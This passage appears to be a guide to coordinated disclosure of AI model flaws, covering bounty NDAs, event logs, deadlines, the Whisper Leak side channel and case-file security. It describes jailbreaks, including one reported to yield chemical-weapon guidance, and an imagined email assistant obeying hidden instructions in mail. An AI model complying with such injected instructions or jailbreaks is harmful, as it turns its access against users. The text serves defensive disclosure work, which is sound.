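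In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. He and Gleave also tried Google's thumbs-down button, but got no acknowledgement and had no way to describe the method behind a jailbreak.

Vendors may even have a reason not to record a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the records could later help someone prove negligence. This would explain a vendor's silence, but so would an overworked safety team. Either way, the reporter should keep any message that rejects her finding as out of scope, since it may be the only proof that the vendor received her report.

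### The argument over secrecy

Vendors can argue that some weaknesses have no quick fix. Anthropic has said that no model provider can currently achieve perfect jailbreak resistance, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). It tries instead to ensure that jailbreaks are narrow or require a lot of resources to produce. Its draft severity framework accounts for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability of the model and will take a long time to patch. If a reporter published one after 90 days, attackers could copy it before the vendor had any defense to deploy.

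Keeping the technique secret is itself a mitigation in such a case. One of the framework's four measures is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score on this measure, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The severity rating can therefore depend on the reporter keeping the jailbreak confidential, and anyone who records the rating should note this.

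Critics reply that the NDAs go further than this argument requires. The argument justifies hiding a working prompt until the vendor has dealt with it, but the NDA for Anthropic's biology bounty also covers resolved jailbreaks. These may still work on other companies' models, which is a reason to keep the text from the public but also to tell those companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also doubt that fixes are always slow, since they say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

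They also argue that secrecy protects vendors' reputations. A vendor that grades jailbreaks of its own model and advertises the model's resistance has a reason to play down a serious finding, and an NDA prevents the finder from objecting in public. The complaint is older than jailbreak bounties. When OpenAI's early bounty programme barred people who reported flaws from publishing them, TechTarget noted that NDAs had long frustrated researchers because the agreements denied them credit and let vendors patch flaws silently.

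Vendors give themselves more freedom to disclose when they are the ones reporting. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the disclosure window for bugs the company finds in other people's software. In November, the window went from 90 days to 30 for high and critical severity bugs, and to 45 for the rest. OpenAI sets no fixed timelines but reserves the right to disclose in the public interest. These policies cover ordinary software, which is usually easier to fix than a model, but Anthropic's public bounty also covers ordinary software and gives its reporters no such deadline.

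The critics have shown that the terms would allow a vendor to hide inaction, but not how often this happens. Their evidence comes largely from their own dealings with vendors, and better evidence would be hard to collect because the people who have it may have signed NDAs.

### Keeping the content secret but publishing the dates

The two sides disagree mainly about content, so one compromise is to keep the content secret and publish only the dates and status. Google's Project Zero team does something similar for software bugs it reports to other companies. For the email assistant, a public entry might read: "Report 2026-014 to Example Mail. Sent 4 March 2026. Acknowledged 6 March. Status on 4 June: not fixed."

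An attacker would learn that the product has an unrepaired flaw, though not how to exploit it. This reveals little about a general-purpose model, since Anthropic says that no provider can stop every jailbreak. It reveals more about a small product that mainly reads email from strangers, because the attacker could guess where to look. The parties could name the vendor but not the product, or delay the entry for a few weeks.

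The entry would show everyone else that three months had passed without a fix, but not whether the delay mattered. For example, Amazon found a jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5 to write proofs of concept, which show that a software bug can be exploited. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that this was the main worry. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen a copy of the findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work. The word "unresolved" would not have helped readers choose between these accounts. A severity rating would help, provided the entry also includes who assigned it.

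*Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes ordinary software bugs that the firm Alt Security found in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The firm said that vendors had fixed the five flaws it had publicly identified, but that many of the dozens it had disclosed privately still awaited fixes. Publicity might speed up repairs, or the firm might publish only once a fix exists. The date of each report and each fix would help to distinguish between these explanations.

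A flaw's status can also be misleading. Example Mail might call its flaw fixed after the rate falls from 14 in 50 to 2 in 50. The entry should therefore give the vendor's status and the reporter's separately, for example "vendor: fixed; reporter: reduced, still present".

Most of the terms in the table would forbid such an entry, at least for a time, so she has to ask permission before she signs. One sentence would grant it: "Either party may publish the dates of the report and replies and the current status, but not the content." An entry without the content would not help another vendor find the same flaw, so she also needs permission to share the content privately with affected vendors and regulators. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose exceptions of this kind, and would also let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. If the vendor refuses, she can give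 up the bounty and look for a route without an NDA, such as a public form or CERT/CC.

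## Logging dates, contacts and the vendor's response

Once the terms are settled, the researcher sends her report and keeps an event log, a dated list of what each party did. She will rely on this log if the parties later disagree about their exchanges.

### Adding entries without changing old ones

She adds entries to the log but never edits or deletes them. When an entry is wrong, she adds a correction and leaves the original in place. This makes the log a little untidy, but an outsider would have no reason to trust a log that its owner could have rewritten. The log for the email assistant might look like this by mid-June 2026, with the company and dates still imaginary.

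| No. | Happened | Entered | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March | 3 March | Found: the researcher sees the assistant obey hidden instructions | Her notes |
| 2 | 3 March | 3 March | Confirmed: the flaw appears in 14 of 50 runs | Transcripts 1–50 |
| 3 | 4 March | 4 March | Sent: report submitted through Example Mail's security form | Copy of the report |
| 4 | 4 March | 4 March | Acknowledged: Example Mail replies | Email A |
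| 5 | 4 March | 6 March | Correction to entry 4: the reply was automatic, so the status is still "no reply" | Email A |
| 6 | 6 March | 6 March | Acknowledged: a member of the security team confirms receipt | Email B |
| 7 | 11 March | 11 March | Vendor rates the flaw medium and continues its review | Email C |
| 8 | 20 April | 20 April | Researcher asks for news | Email D |
| 9 | 4 May | 4 May | Escalated: no answer to email D, so the researcher contacts CERT/CC | Email E |
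| 10 | 15 June | 16 June | Mitigated: vendor adds a filter and calls the flaw fixed | Email F |
| 11 | 17 June | 17 June | Retested: the flaw appears in 2 of 50 runs | Transcripts 51–100 |

The two date columns usually match. She logged entry 1 two days late, so its date depends partly on memory and a reader might trust it less. The last column refers to files instead of quoting them, which keeps the attack text out of the log and makes it less likely that she will have to erase something from an entry later.

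A vendor's silence is harder to record because there is no event to log. Entry 8 therefore logs a message that called for a reply, and entry 9 logs that the vendor did not answer. If the vendor phones instead of writing, she can send a short email afterwards summarising the call and log the email.

OpenAI tells people who report vulnerabilities that it will update them when it has noteworthy progress. A month without an update could mean that engineers are working on the problem or that the company has forgotten the report. The regular updates that CISA recommends make it easier to tell which.

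Example Mail should keep its own log, which will include events the researcher cannot see, such as the day her report reached the engineers. Vendors would struggle to follow much of the advice in CISA's July 2026 guide without a log, though the guide does not prescribe one. For example, CISA asks vendors to review their response times, including any difficulty in finding the right development team, and to decide in advance how an urgent report reaches engineers and executives. It also recommends keeping vulnerability reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them. If a report does arrive that way, the vendor should log both the day it reached the company and the day the security team first opened it.

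### What each date means

A few days can decide whether a vendor met its deadline, so both sides need to use the same definitions.

"Found" is the day the reporter first saw the behaviour, and "confirmed" is the day she had reproduced it well enough to report. Neither date starts the vendor's deadline, but both matter if someone asks whether the reporter waited too long, or if two people find the same flaw. Such a duplicate discovery happened in 2026 with two vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the team Calif identified a critical flaw using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security company Wiz independently discovered and reported both vulnerabilities.

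"Sent" is the day the report went to the vendor through a channel the vendor provides for such reports. The deadline should run from this date, because if it ran from the acknowledgement, a vendor could postpone it by not replying. Google's Project Zero also counts from the report (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). Silvanovich adds that the policy assumes good reports, and that vendors can reasonably treat poor ones differently. If the researcher forgot to include the hidden text, Example Mail could fairly ask to start the count on the day she supplied it. The log should then show both dates and any agreement to move the deadline.

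When a flaw affects several vendors, each vendor's report has its own sent date. If the researcher warns a second company 40 days after Example Mail and publishes 90 days after her original report, the second company gets only 50 days' notice. She can avoid this by notifying every company on the same day, or by setting one publication date that gives the last company notified enough time.

The "acknowledged" date is the day a person at the vendor confirmed receipt, which is why entry 5 corrects entry 4. Example Mail took two business days to acknowledge the report, within the two to three that CISA suggests. OpenAI aims for three. "Escalated" can mean that the reporter took the case to a coordinator or the vendor's staff took it to their executives, so the entry has to name whoever became involved.

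"Mitigated" is the day the change reached users, which may be later than the day the engineers finished it. A vendor that introduces a change gradually should give the first and last days of the rollout. "Retested" is the day the reporter repeated the original test on the changed system. The new count goes beside that date.

"Published" may need more than one entry, because a vendor or reporter can reveal that a flaw exists weeks before explaining how it works.

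### Giving each party a status

A status summarises a party's position on a given day, and six statuses are enough for most cases. The table shows their approximate equivalents in two existing systems: CSAF, a machine-readable format for security advisories, and the vulnerability notes that CERT/CC publishes from its case-handling platform, VINCE.

| Status | When to use it | Nearest CSAF party status | Nearest status in a CERT/CC note |
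|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | No person at the vendor has answered | Contact attempted | Unknown |
| Under review | The vendor has confirmed receipt but not reached a conclusion | Open | Unknown |
| Disputed | The vendor thinks the report is wrong or the behaviour is not a flaw | Disputed | Not affected |
| Declined | The vendor will not act, but does not deny the behaviour | Completed | Affected or unknown |
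| Mitigated | A change has made the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful | In progress or completed | Affected |
| Fixed | A change has removed the flaw, as far as tests can show | Completed | Affected |

The difference between "disputed" and "declined" matters most when a vendor closes a report. For example, a report rejected under OpenAI's 50% threshold would be "declined". The log should also record the vendor's reason, such as "out of scope" or "too rare".

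CISA recommends CSAF for advisories. In version 2.0, an advisory can list the parties involved and give each one a role, a status, a date and a short summary. "Completed" means that a party has finished investigating and that readers should expect nothing more from it, so a vendor can have this status whether it fixed the flaw or refused to. A separate field for remedies can record the refusal as "no fix planned". CSAF also has a status for parties that nobody has contacted, which would be useful for AI flaws because the reporter may know of other models that could be affected but not have written to their developers yet.

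The role field contains a word such as "vendor" or "coordinator", not a company's name. This works when a case has one vendor, but when it has twenty, someone has to put the names in the summaries.

CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* also directs reporters to VINCE. CERT/CC's notes mainly show whether a flaw affects each vendor's products, so they do not distinguish a vendor that is still investigating from one that never answered. But they do list each vendor, the date CERT/CC notified it, and whether it has provided a statement.

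Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* is a simpler public log. For each open bug, it lists the vendor, product, report date, deadline and whether the vendor has asked for extra time. Closed bugs move to another table as "fixed", "working as intended" or "won't fix", which correspond roughly to fixed, disputed and declined. Open bugs have no status, so readers cannot tell whether a vendor is active or silent.

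### Current deadlines for software bugs

Anthropic, Project Zero and OpenAI all look for bugs in other people's software and publish rules for disclosing them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new deadlines for reports sent from 1 January 2027. Earlier reports keep the old 90-day deadline. Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity bug to a software company on 4 January:

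| Date in 2027 | Days since the report | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 0 | Anthropic sends the report |
| 19 January | 15 | If nobody has responded, Anthropic takes the bug to an outside coordinator |
| 3 February | 30 | The deadline expires |
| 17 February | 44 | The extended deadline expires, if the vendor was making progress and Anthropic granted its request for 14 more days |

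These are targets, and Anthropic reserves the right to change them in difficult cases. It may share some information earlier if a patch comes out before the deadline. After a patch, it generally waits 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install it. If the vendor released a patch on 25 January, Anthropic would publish the full details around 24 February. If the patch came out on 3 February, the last day of the ordinary deadline, it would publish them on about 5 March.

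The deadline also depends on severity. Bugs below high severity get 45 days, and if Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about the rating, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's. If the company rated this bug medium, the deadline would move to 18 February, a day later than an extension would have allowed. The log therefore has to record who set the rating and when, or a reader may think Anthropic missed its own deadline. A bug that attackers are already using gets seven days regardless of its rating, and may get seven more.

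Anthropic has missed deadlines. In November 2026 it wrote that it had not yet published some high and critical severity bugs more than 90 days after reporting them, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. Outsiders can judge such delays only if the log shows when the original deadline passed and who extended it.

Project Zero's rules have fewer exceptions. Since 13 November 2026 it has published each bug 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. A bug's severity doesn't change the deadline, because it affects how much damage the bug can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Project Zero still treats bugs differently if attackers are using them or the details are already public, and it will publish early if the vendor asks.

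Project Zero also dropped the delay between a patch and publication. Under an older version of its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team published the details 30 days after the fix, so a bug fixed on day 47 became public on day 77, and one fixed on day 83 became public on day 113. Both would now become public on day 90, which is 13 days later for the first bug, unless its vendor asks for early publication, and 23 days earlier for the second. Silvanovich argues that attackers with AI tools can work out a bug from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of safety. Anthropic still thinks the 30 days are useful. Both could be right, since the delay may still hinder attackers without good tools.

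Both organisations shortened their deadlines because they expect attackers to find the same bugs sooner. Anthropic reports that different people are finding the same bug more often, but gives no figures. Project Zero is moving gradually because vendors warned that a sudden change could expose users, push staff to fix the bugs it reports ahead of worse ones, or lead companies that cannot meet the deadline to stop trying. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins has warned that maintainers may burn out. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every bug Project Zero sent them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. Project Zero's reports are unusually thorough, though, so those projects may need longer to fix bugs that other people report.

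In June 2025, OpenAI chose to set no default disclosure deadline, as it expected its models to find more complex bugs, which might take longer to repair properly. Its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* still allows it to publish with the vendor's permission, among other circumstances, and to tell bodies such as CISA without the vendor's consent. OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan, based on its work on PHP, that lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*).

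### Whether these deadlines suit model behaviour

These policies concern bugs in code, but parts of them would work well for model behaviour. One is counting from the day of the report, which requires no agreement about the flaw. Project Zero used to need such agreement because its deadlines depended partly on whether a bug was fixed. Silvanovich writes that the team often had to contact a vendor several times to settle this, and that it was particularly difficult for code running only on the vendor's servers. Hosted models have the same problem, and a fix for one may only make the flaw rarer. Project Zero will still track fixes, but they no longer affect the publication date.

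Waiting to publish a vulnerability's details after a patch is mostly unnecessary for hosted models, because users have nothing to install and attackers have no patch to study. The wait still makes sense for models that people download and run themselves.

The length of the deadline is harder to transfer to AI. Thirty days may be enough to add a filter but not to retrain a model and check that the training hasn't damaged something else. The software policies allow for slow repairs. Anthropic agrees on separate timelines for flaws that require changes to a shared technical specification, and Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws. Anthropic also tries to warn all affected projects before publishing a weakness they share, which is a sensible rule for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.

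With an open-ended timeline, no deadline forces the researcher to publish an attack that still works, but the vendor has little reason to hurry and outsiders have no date to check. For model behaviour, it is better to set separate deadlines for the vendor's answer and for publishing the attack. The researcher could ask Example Mail to acknowledge her report within three business days and give a status with reasons within 30 days, and could negotiate a later date for publishing the hidden text. The 30-day limit is borrowed from software, but here it applies to a decision, which should take less time than retraining.

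### Rebuilding the log of Whisper Leak

The disclosure of Whisper Leak, a privacy flaw in AI chatbots, shows how much a public account can leave out. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of the pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained software to guess from these patterns whether someone had asked about the legality of money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models they tested, they projected that an eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of such conversations without a false alarm, even with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one. They acknowledge that they extrapolated this from a much smaller test.

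Both researchers worked at Microsoft, whose security team helped them notify the providers. Their statement contains enough to rebuild part of the log:

| Date | Event | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Researchers begin notifying 28 providers | Sent to all 28 | Most of the names; the day each report went out |
| August 2025 | OpenAI mitigates the flaw | Mitigated | Exact date; date of first reply |
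| August 2025 | xAI addresses it | Fixed or mitigated | What changed; retest results |
| September 2025 | Mistral AI deploys fixes | Fixed or mitigated | What changed; retest results |
| October 2025 | Microsoft rates the risk moderate and deploys fixes | Mitigated | Exact date; date of first reply |
| By November 2025 | Other providers decline | Declined | Names, number and reasons |
| By November 2025 | Several providers have not answered repeated messages | No reply | Names, number, and when and where the researchers wrote |
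| November 2025 | Researchers publish | Published | When they chose the date |

"Mitigated" describes OpenAI's and Microsoft's responses because both companies now add filler of random length to each piece of a reply. In a test on one model hosted by Microsoft, this lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% would mean it separated the topic perfectly from everything else. McDonald and Bar Or thought the attack was probably no longer practical with current methods, but did not claim the flaw was gone.

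The dates give only the month, so it is hard to say how quickly the providers acted. If the reports all went out in June, OpenAI and xAI took between 32 and 91 days, Mistral between 63 and 121, and Microsoft between 93 and 152. None of them would have met a 30-day deadline, and Microsoft would have missed a 90-day one. These are the only four providers known to have acted, so the case offers some support for giving AI companies more than 30 days to make a change. But a provider that received its report in July would have been faster than these ranges suggest. The log could also show whether the researchers set their November publication date before or after they knew when their own employer would be ready.

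The number of providers is also uncertain. The 28 models in the results table come from 11 hosting companies, so the researchers may have notified 17 others or counted models as providers. The four dated fixes could therefore represent four of 28 providers or four of 11. The researchers also thank Meta for its help without saying what it did. Meta develops the Llama models, which they tested on servers run by Groq and Lambda. A fuller log would list the developer and the host separately, because either might be able to make the fix.

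Seven hosts in the results table have no dated response: Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Groq and Lambda. Readers cannot tell whether a particular host declined, stayed silent or acted without an entry in the statement. This matters to anyone who uses those services to discuss an illness or a legal problem. The gap is also unfair to a provider with a good reason to decline. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, for instance, already sent words in groups, which can make the attack harder, although the researchers found that some of their models still leaked. If one of them declined on those grounds, a statement that gave its name and reason would have let readers judge the argument instead of suspecting that the company had ignored the report.

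Withholding the names of providers that did not respond would do little to keep attackers away from unprotected services, because Whisper Leak gives the attack's score for each model by name and links to the code. A better reason for caution in naming these providers is that a report sent to an abandoned address may never have reached anyone who could answer it. CERT/CC's notes show one way to handle this. They name the vendor, give the date of notification and say that the vendor has provided no statement. For Whisper Leak, the dates of the follow-up messages and the type of address used would help readers tell a provider that ignored the warning from one that may never have received it.

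## Deciding who may see which part of the case file

The case file is better divided into four layers, so that its owner can decide separately who may see each one. Someone who wants to know which providers ignored the Whisper Leak researchers needs names and dates but not the attack code, while an engineer repairing a chatbot needs the code but not the correspondence. If the file is a single folder, its owner can only share all of it or none of it.

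| Layer | Who needs it | What a leak would cost | Where to keep it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index entry: case number, vendor, dates, status | Anyone judging how fast the vendor acted | Little; attackers learn that a flaw exists | A shared list, public if the terms allow | Never |
| Event log | The parties, the coordinator, anyone settling a dispute | Some embarrassment, and hints about where to look | Private storage, with a copy for each party | Never, if it names no individuals |
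| Technical account: attack text, transcripts, settings, counts | Engineers making the repair, other affected vendors, a reviewer | Attackers can copy a working attack | Encrypted, with a record of who opens it | Two years after the case closes, or later if a dispute is still open |
| Hazardous or personal material | One or two qualified reviewers | Harm to people outside the case, which no repair can undo | Encrypted separately, with no spare copies | As soon as a reviewer has recorded what it shows |

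The researcher who tested the email assistant used invented mail, so her last layer is empty.

Letters often contain material from more than one layer. Email C from Example Mail might contain the severity rating and a quotation from the hidden text. She can file the email with the technical account and copy only the date and the rating into the log. She should also write "a member of the security team" in the log instead of a name, because she cannot remove a name later without altering an old entry.

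Even an index entry reveals something about a flaw. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of software bugs and passes them to vendors, lists cases that are still under embargo. vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-29475* (2026) reproduces its entry for an OpenAI flaw, with the finders' names, the report date of 24 February and the deadline of 24 June. The entry also rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10, and the details behind the score show that an attacker needs local access and some action by the user, but no login. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises maintainers who announce a coming security release to give the date but never the component, the symptom or the versions, because vague teasers invite people to look for the flaw. An index entry for an unrepaired flaw should likewise leave out what kind of flaw it is.

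### What thieves have taken from vendors

In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that someone had broken into its bug tracker, Bugzilla, using the password of a user who could read secret security bugs. The user had apparently reused it on another website that suffered a breach. Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) reports that the intruder opened 185 private bugs, 53 of them severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the 53 in the released browser. Of the other ten, two went unfixed for less than a week after the intruder read them, five for between 7 and 36 days, and three for 131, 157 and 335 days.

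As far as Mozilla knows, attackers used only one of these bugs. They used it to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a news site in Russia. The bug was open for less than 36 days, so attackers needed only a fairly short time to exploit it.

Quick fixes made most of the stolen security records useless against people who kept Firefox up to date. Such fixes would protect people less if someone stole an AI vendor's files, because a jailbreak that one vendor has blocked may still work on another vendor's model.

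According to *The Right Fix*, an account by a Mozilla engineer, the intruder searched Bugzilla specifically for "confused deputy" bugs, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing its own privileges. The email assistant's flaw is much like this, since a stranger gets the assistant to use its access to someone else's mail. A search box that covers every open case is convenient for staff, but it also lets a thief find a particular kind of flaw without reading through every case.

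Microsoft suffered a similar theft in 2013 and did not tell the public. Five former employees described it four years later in Reuters' *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack* (2017). The database held descriptions of critical, unfixed flaws in products including Windows, and little more than a password protected it. Microsoft declined to discuss the theft, so there is no count like Mozilla's.

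The former employees said that Microsoft compared the dates of later attacks on other organisations with the dates when each flaw was added to the database and patched. Some of the flaws had been used in attacks, but Microsoft concluded that the attackers could have learned of them elsewhere. Three of the five former employees thought Microsoft had too little data to settle the question. It had relied partly on automatic crash reports, and skilled attacks often don't cause a crash.

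The security company F5 found intruders in its systems on 9 August 2025 and announced the breach on 15 October. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) describes the intruders as state hackers with long-term access. They took source code and what F5 called "information about undisclosed vulnerabilities we were working on" (quoted in Underhill, *F5 Breach*, 2025).

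### Locking the file and recording who opens it

After the thefts, Mozilla and Microsoft began requiring two-factor authentication. Microsoft also separated its bug database from the rest of the company network. Mozilla reduced the number of people with privileged access and limited what each of them could see, so that a thief with one login would get less. Example Mail could likewise give its press office the event log but restrict the technical account of the vulnerability to the engineers assigned to the case.

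Encryption protects the file if someone steals the laptop or intercepts the email. Many vendors publish a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message that only the vendor can unlock. OpenAI links to one in the file that lists its security contacts. Ordinary encrypted email usually leaves the subject line readable, so the researcher should put the case number there, not a description of the flaw. Encryption does not stop an intruder who has logged in as a legitimate user, as the one at Mozilla had.

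An access log records who opened which document and when. People who can read the case file should not be able to edit the log. Mozilla could count the 185 bugs that a thief had opened because it had such a log. Without one, a vendor has to assume that the thief read everything.

Someone also has to check the log. Mozilla's intruder had access from at least September 2014, and possibly a year earlier, but Mozilla did not discover this until August 2015. It has since increased its checks on what privileged users do. Investigators can tell from the log what a thief read, but finding out what the thief did with it is much harder, as Microsoft's former employees found.

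A researcher working alone can hardly run a system like this, but she can keep the technical account in an encrypted folder, store a backup somewhere else, and list everyone who has received a copy. She will need the list if the attack text leaks or when the copies have to be deleted.

### Marking what recipients may pass on

Once Example Mail has the report, the researcher depends on its staff not to forward it too widely. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to tell one another who may receive a document. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the standard. Version 2.0 has applied since August 2022 and has four labels, one with a stricter variant.

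| Label | Who may see the document | Use for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Index entry, once the parties may publish it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not the public | A general warning about hidden text in emails |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where they need to know | Event log |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation only | Technical account |
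| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only | Hazardous or personal material |

The difference between the two AMBER labels is easy to miss. If the researcher marks the technical account AMBER, Example Mail may send it to business customers who need it, and they would then have a working attack. AMBER+STRICT prevents this, but it also stops Example Mail from sending the account to its model supplier, which may have to make the repair. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* explains that a recipient who wants to share more widely must first ask the sender. RED would be too strict here, because the person who opened the report could not show it to an engineer.

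According to *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the label should appear in the subject line of an email and again directly before the information it covers. If one message contains both the log and the attack text, each part needs its own label.

TLP depends on the recipient's cooperation. Nothing stops an engineer from pasting an AMBER+STRICT report into a public chatbot to get a summary, and the engineer may not think of this as sharing it with another company. The labels also don't cover deletion, so the researcher has to state separately when a document should be deleted.

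### Keeping the reporter's name apart from the finding

The engineers who repair the flaw rarely need to know who found it. The reporter's name, address, payment details and wishes about public credit can go on a separate contact sheet marked RED, while the rest of the file uses the case number. Then, if the technical account leaks, it does not identify the reporter to someone who might threaten them.

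The case file can still identify the researcher after she removes her name from the report. Screenshots and documents can carry the author's name in their properties, and the lunch-order transcripts show the addresses of both test accounts. The session identifiers are harder to deal with because they also let the vendor trace the account. She cannot easily give Example Mail this evidence and remain anonymous to it, but she can still keep her name from everyone else who reads the file.

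In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, three systems allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can be especially useful because it can pass on questions without revealing who answers them.

When a reporter is anonymous, later readers can't tell whether the reporter worked for a competitor or had a financial interest in the result. A coordinator that knows the reporter's identity could record either fact in the log without giving the name.

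### Choosing who hears early

Some organisations outside the case can protect people if they learn of a flaw before the public does. In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a way to choose them, for critical flaws in widely used software. This is the five-stage plan that came out of its work on PHP. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* describes the stages:

1. The software's maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix.
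2. Affected organisations get a head start. A hosting provider might test a mitigation, for example, and a security company might write rules to block the attack.
3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP, these included CISA and the White House's Super Intelligence Force.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, hosting providers and operators.
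5. After releasing the patch, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

An organisation's claim to early access depends on whether it can protect others, how much time it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep sensitive details safe. The maintainers make the final decision. The amount of detail each participant receives depends on their job, and ranges from attack signs to look for in network logs up to a working exploit.

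Suppose another company, Example Legal, sells law firms an email assistant built on the same model. It has a protective role because it can add a filter for its users, which may take two weeks. If it keeps its bug reports in a tracker that all its staff can read, it fails the third test. Excluding it would leave its users exposed, so the researcher could tell it to turn off automatic forwarding but wait to share the hidden text until the company has a safer place to keep it. A journalist might handle secrets better than either company but cannot protect users, so the journalist can wait.

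The tests and the graded detail would work well for AI flaws. The fourth and fifth stages matter less for a hosted model, which the vendor can repair for everyone, but they would apply to a model that thousands of companies have downloaded. OpenAI has not settled some difficult questions, including how long the secret period should last and how to weigh wider warning against the risk of a leak. The tests could also allow favouritism, since a security company gains a commercial advantage by hearing early. The maintainers should log who received what, on which day, and how each recipient met the three tests, so that others can check for favouritism.

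In the PHP case, a researcher identified the exploitable flaw on 11 August, and the maintainers planned to release the fixes on 22 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Details came out on 20 October, 70 days after the discovery and two days before the planned release. The maintainers released the fixes the next day. The European Union's response team warned that early exploits were already circulating, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*.

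Amazon said it had detected attempts to exploit the flaws before they were announced, according to DonanımHaber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekâsı, PHP'deki kritik açığın bulunmasına yardımcı oldu*. Those attempts may have started only after the details came out. A large group had kept the details secret for most of the time needed to build a difficult fix. It is unclear who revealed them, so the case doesn't show whether telling fewer people would have kept them secret.

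### How an embargo can break without a leak

An embargo can also fail when everyone inside it keeps quiet. Dirty Frag was a pair of flaws in Linux that let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. Hyunwoo Kim, who found them, contacted the Linux kernel's security team on 30 April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026). He then shared the details with a private mailing list for Linux distributors, under a five-day embargo. It's FOSS's *Dirty Frag is a New Linux Exploit That Grants Root* reports that someone else published an exploit that same day, before the distributors had patches ready.

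The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* attributes this to outsiders who had independently found the same class of bug. By contrast, SiCk (2026), who wrote one of the exploits, says in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that a fix for part of the problem had already appeared in Linux's public code, where another researcher pointed out its resemblance to Copy Fail, a recent Linux flaw. SiCk reports working out the attack from the fix and publishing it on 7 May, without having any contact with people inside the embargo or knowing that Kim planned to publish on 12 May.

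SiCk had a reason to deny causing a leak, and this account covers only one of the exploits in circulation. But SiCk named the public fix, so others could check that part. James (2026), a developer of the Linux distribution Gentoo, welcomed the correction in a reply, *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, and said it showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

On this account, the embargo covered Kim's description of the flaw but not the fix, which revealed much of the same information. For open-source software, access to the fix should therefore be restricted in the same way as access to the technical account until release, even though developers normally work on fixes in public. The vendor of a hosted model can more easily keep a fix private. The vendor of a downloadable model has the same problem as Linux if it publishes a new safety filter before users have installed it.

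Independent discovery limits how much secrecy can protect. The Decoder also describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing. The vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Locking his case file would have done little to protect the shop, because at least ten other people already knew about the flaw. When a duplicate report arrives, the vendor should log its date and tell the original reporter, since the agreed embargo may now be too long.

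### One central store or several copies

A coordinator that holds every case file can notice when two vendors are working on the same flaw. It can also apply one set of access rules and keep one access log. But an intruder can take every file at once, which is why FLARE-AI stores no reports by default.

Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of a technical account has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others. If the researcher, the vendor and a coordinator each keep one, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. If a research team and 28 vendors each keep one, that chance rises to 44%. A single central copy would have a 2% chance of leaking, but a leak there might expose 500 flaws instead of one.

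A central store usually adds another copy of the file rather than replacing the existing ones, because the vendor's engineers need the attack text to test a repair. Leaving the files with the parties also leaves attractive targets. Mozilla, Microsoft and F5 all lost records from their own systems, and a large AI vendor's collection of reported jailbreaks would be just as tempting to attackers.

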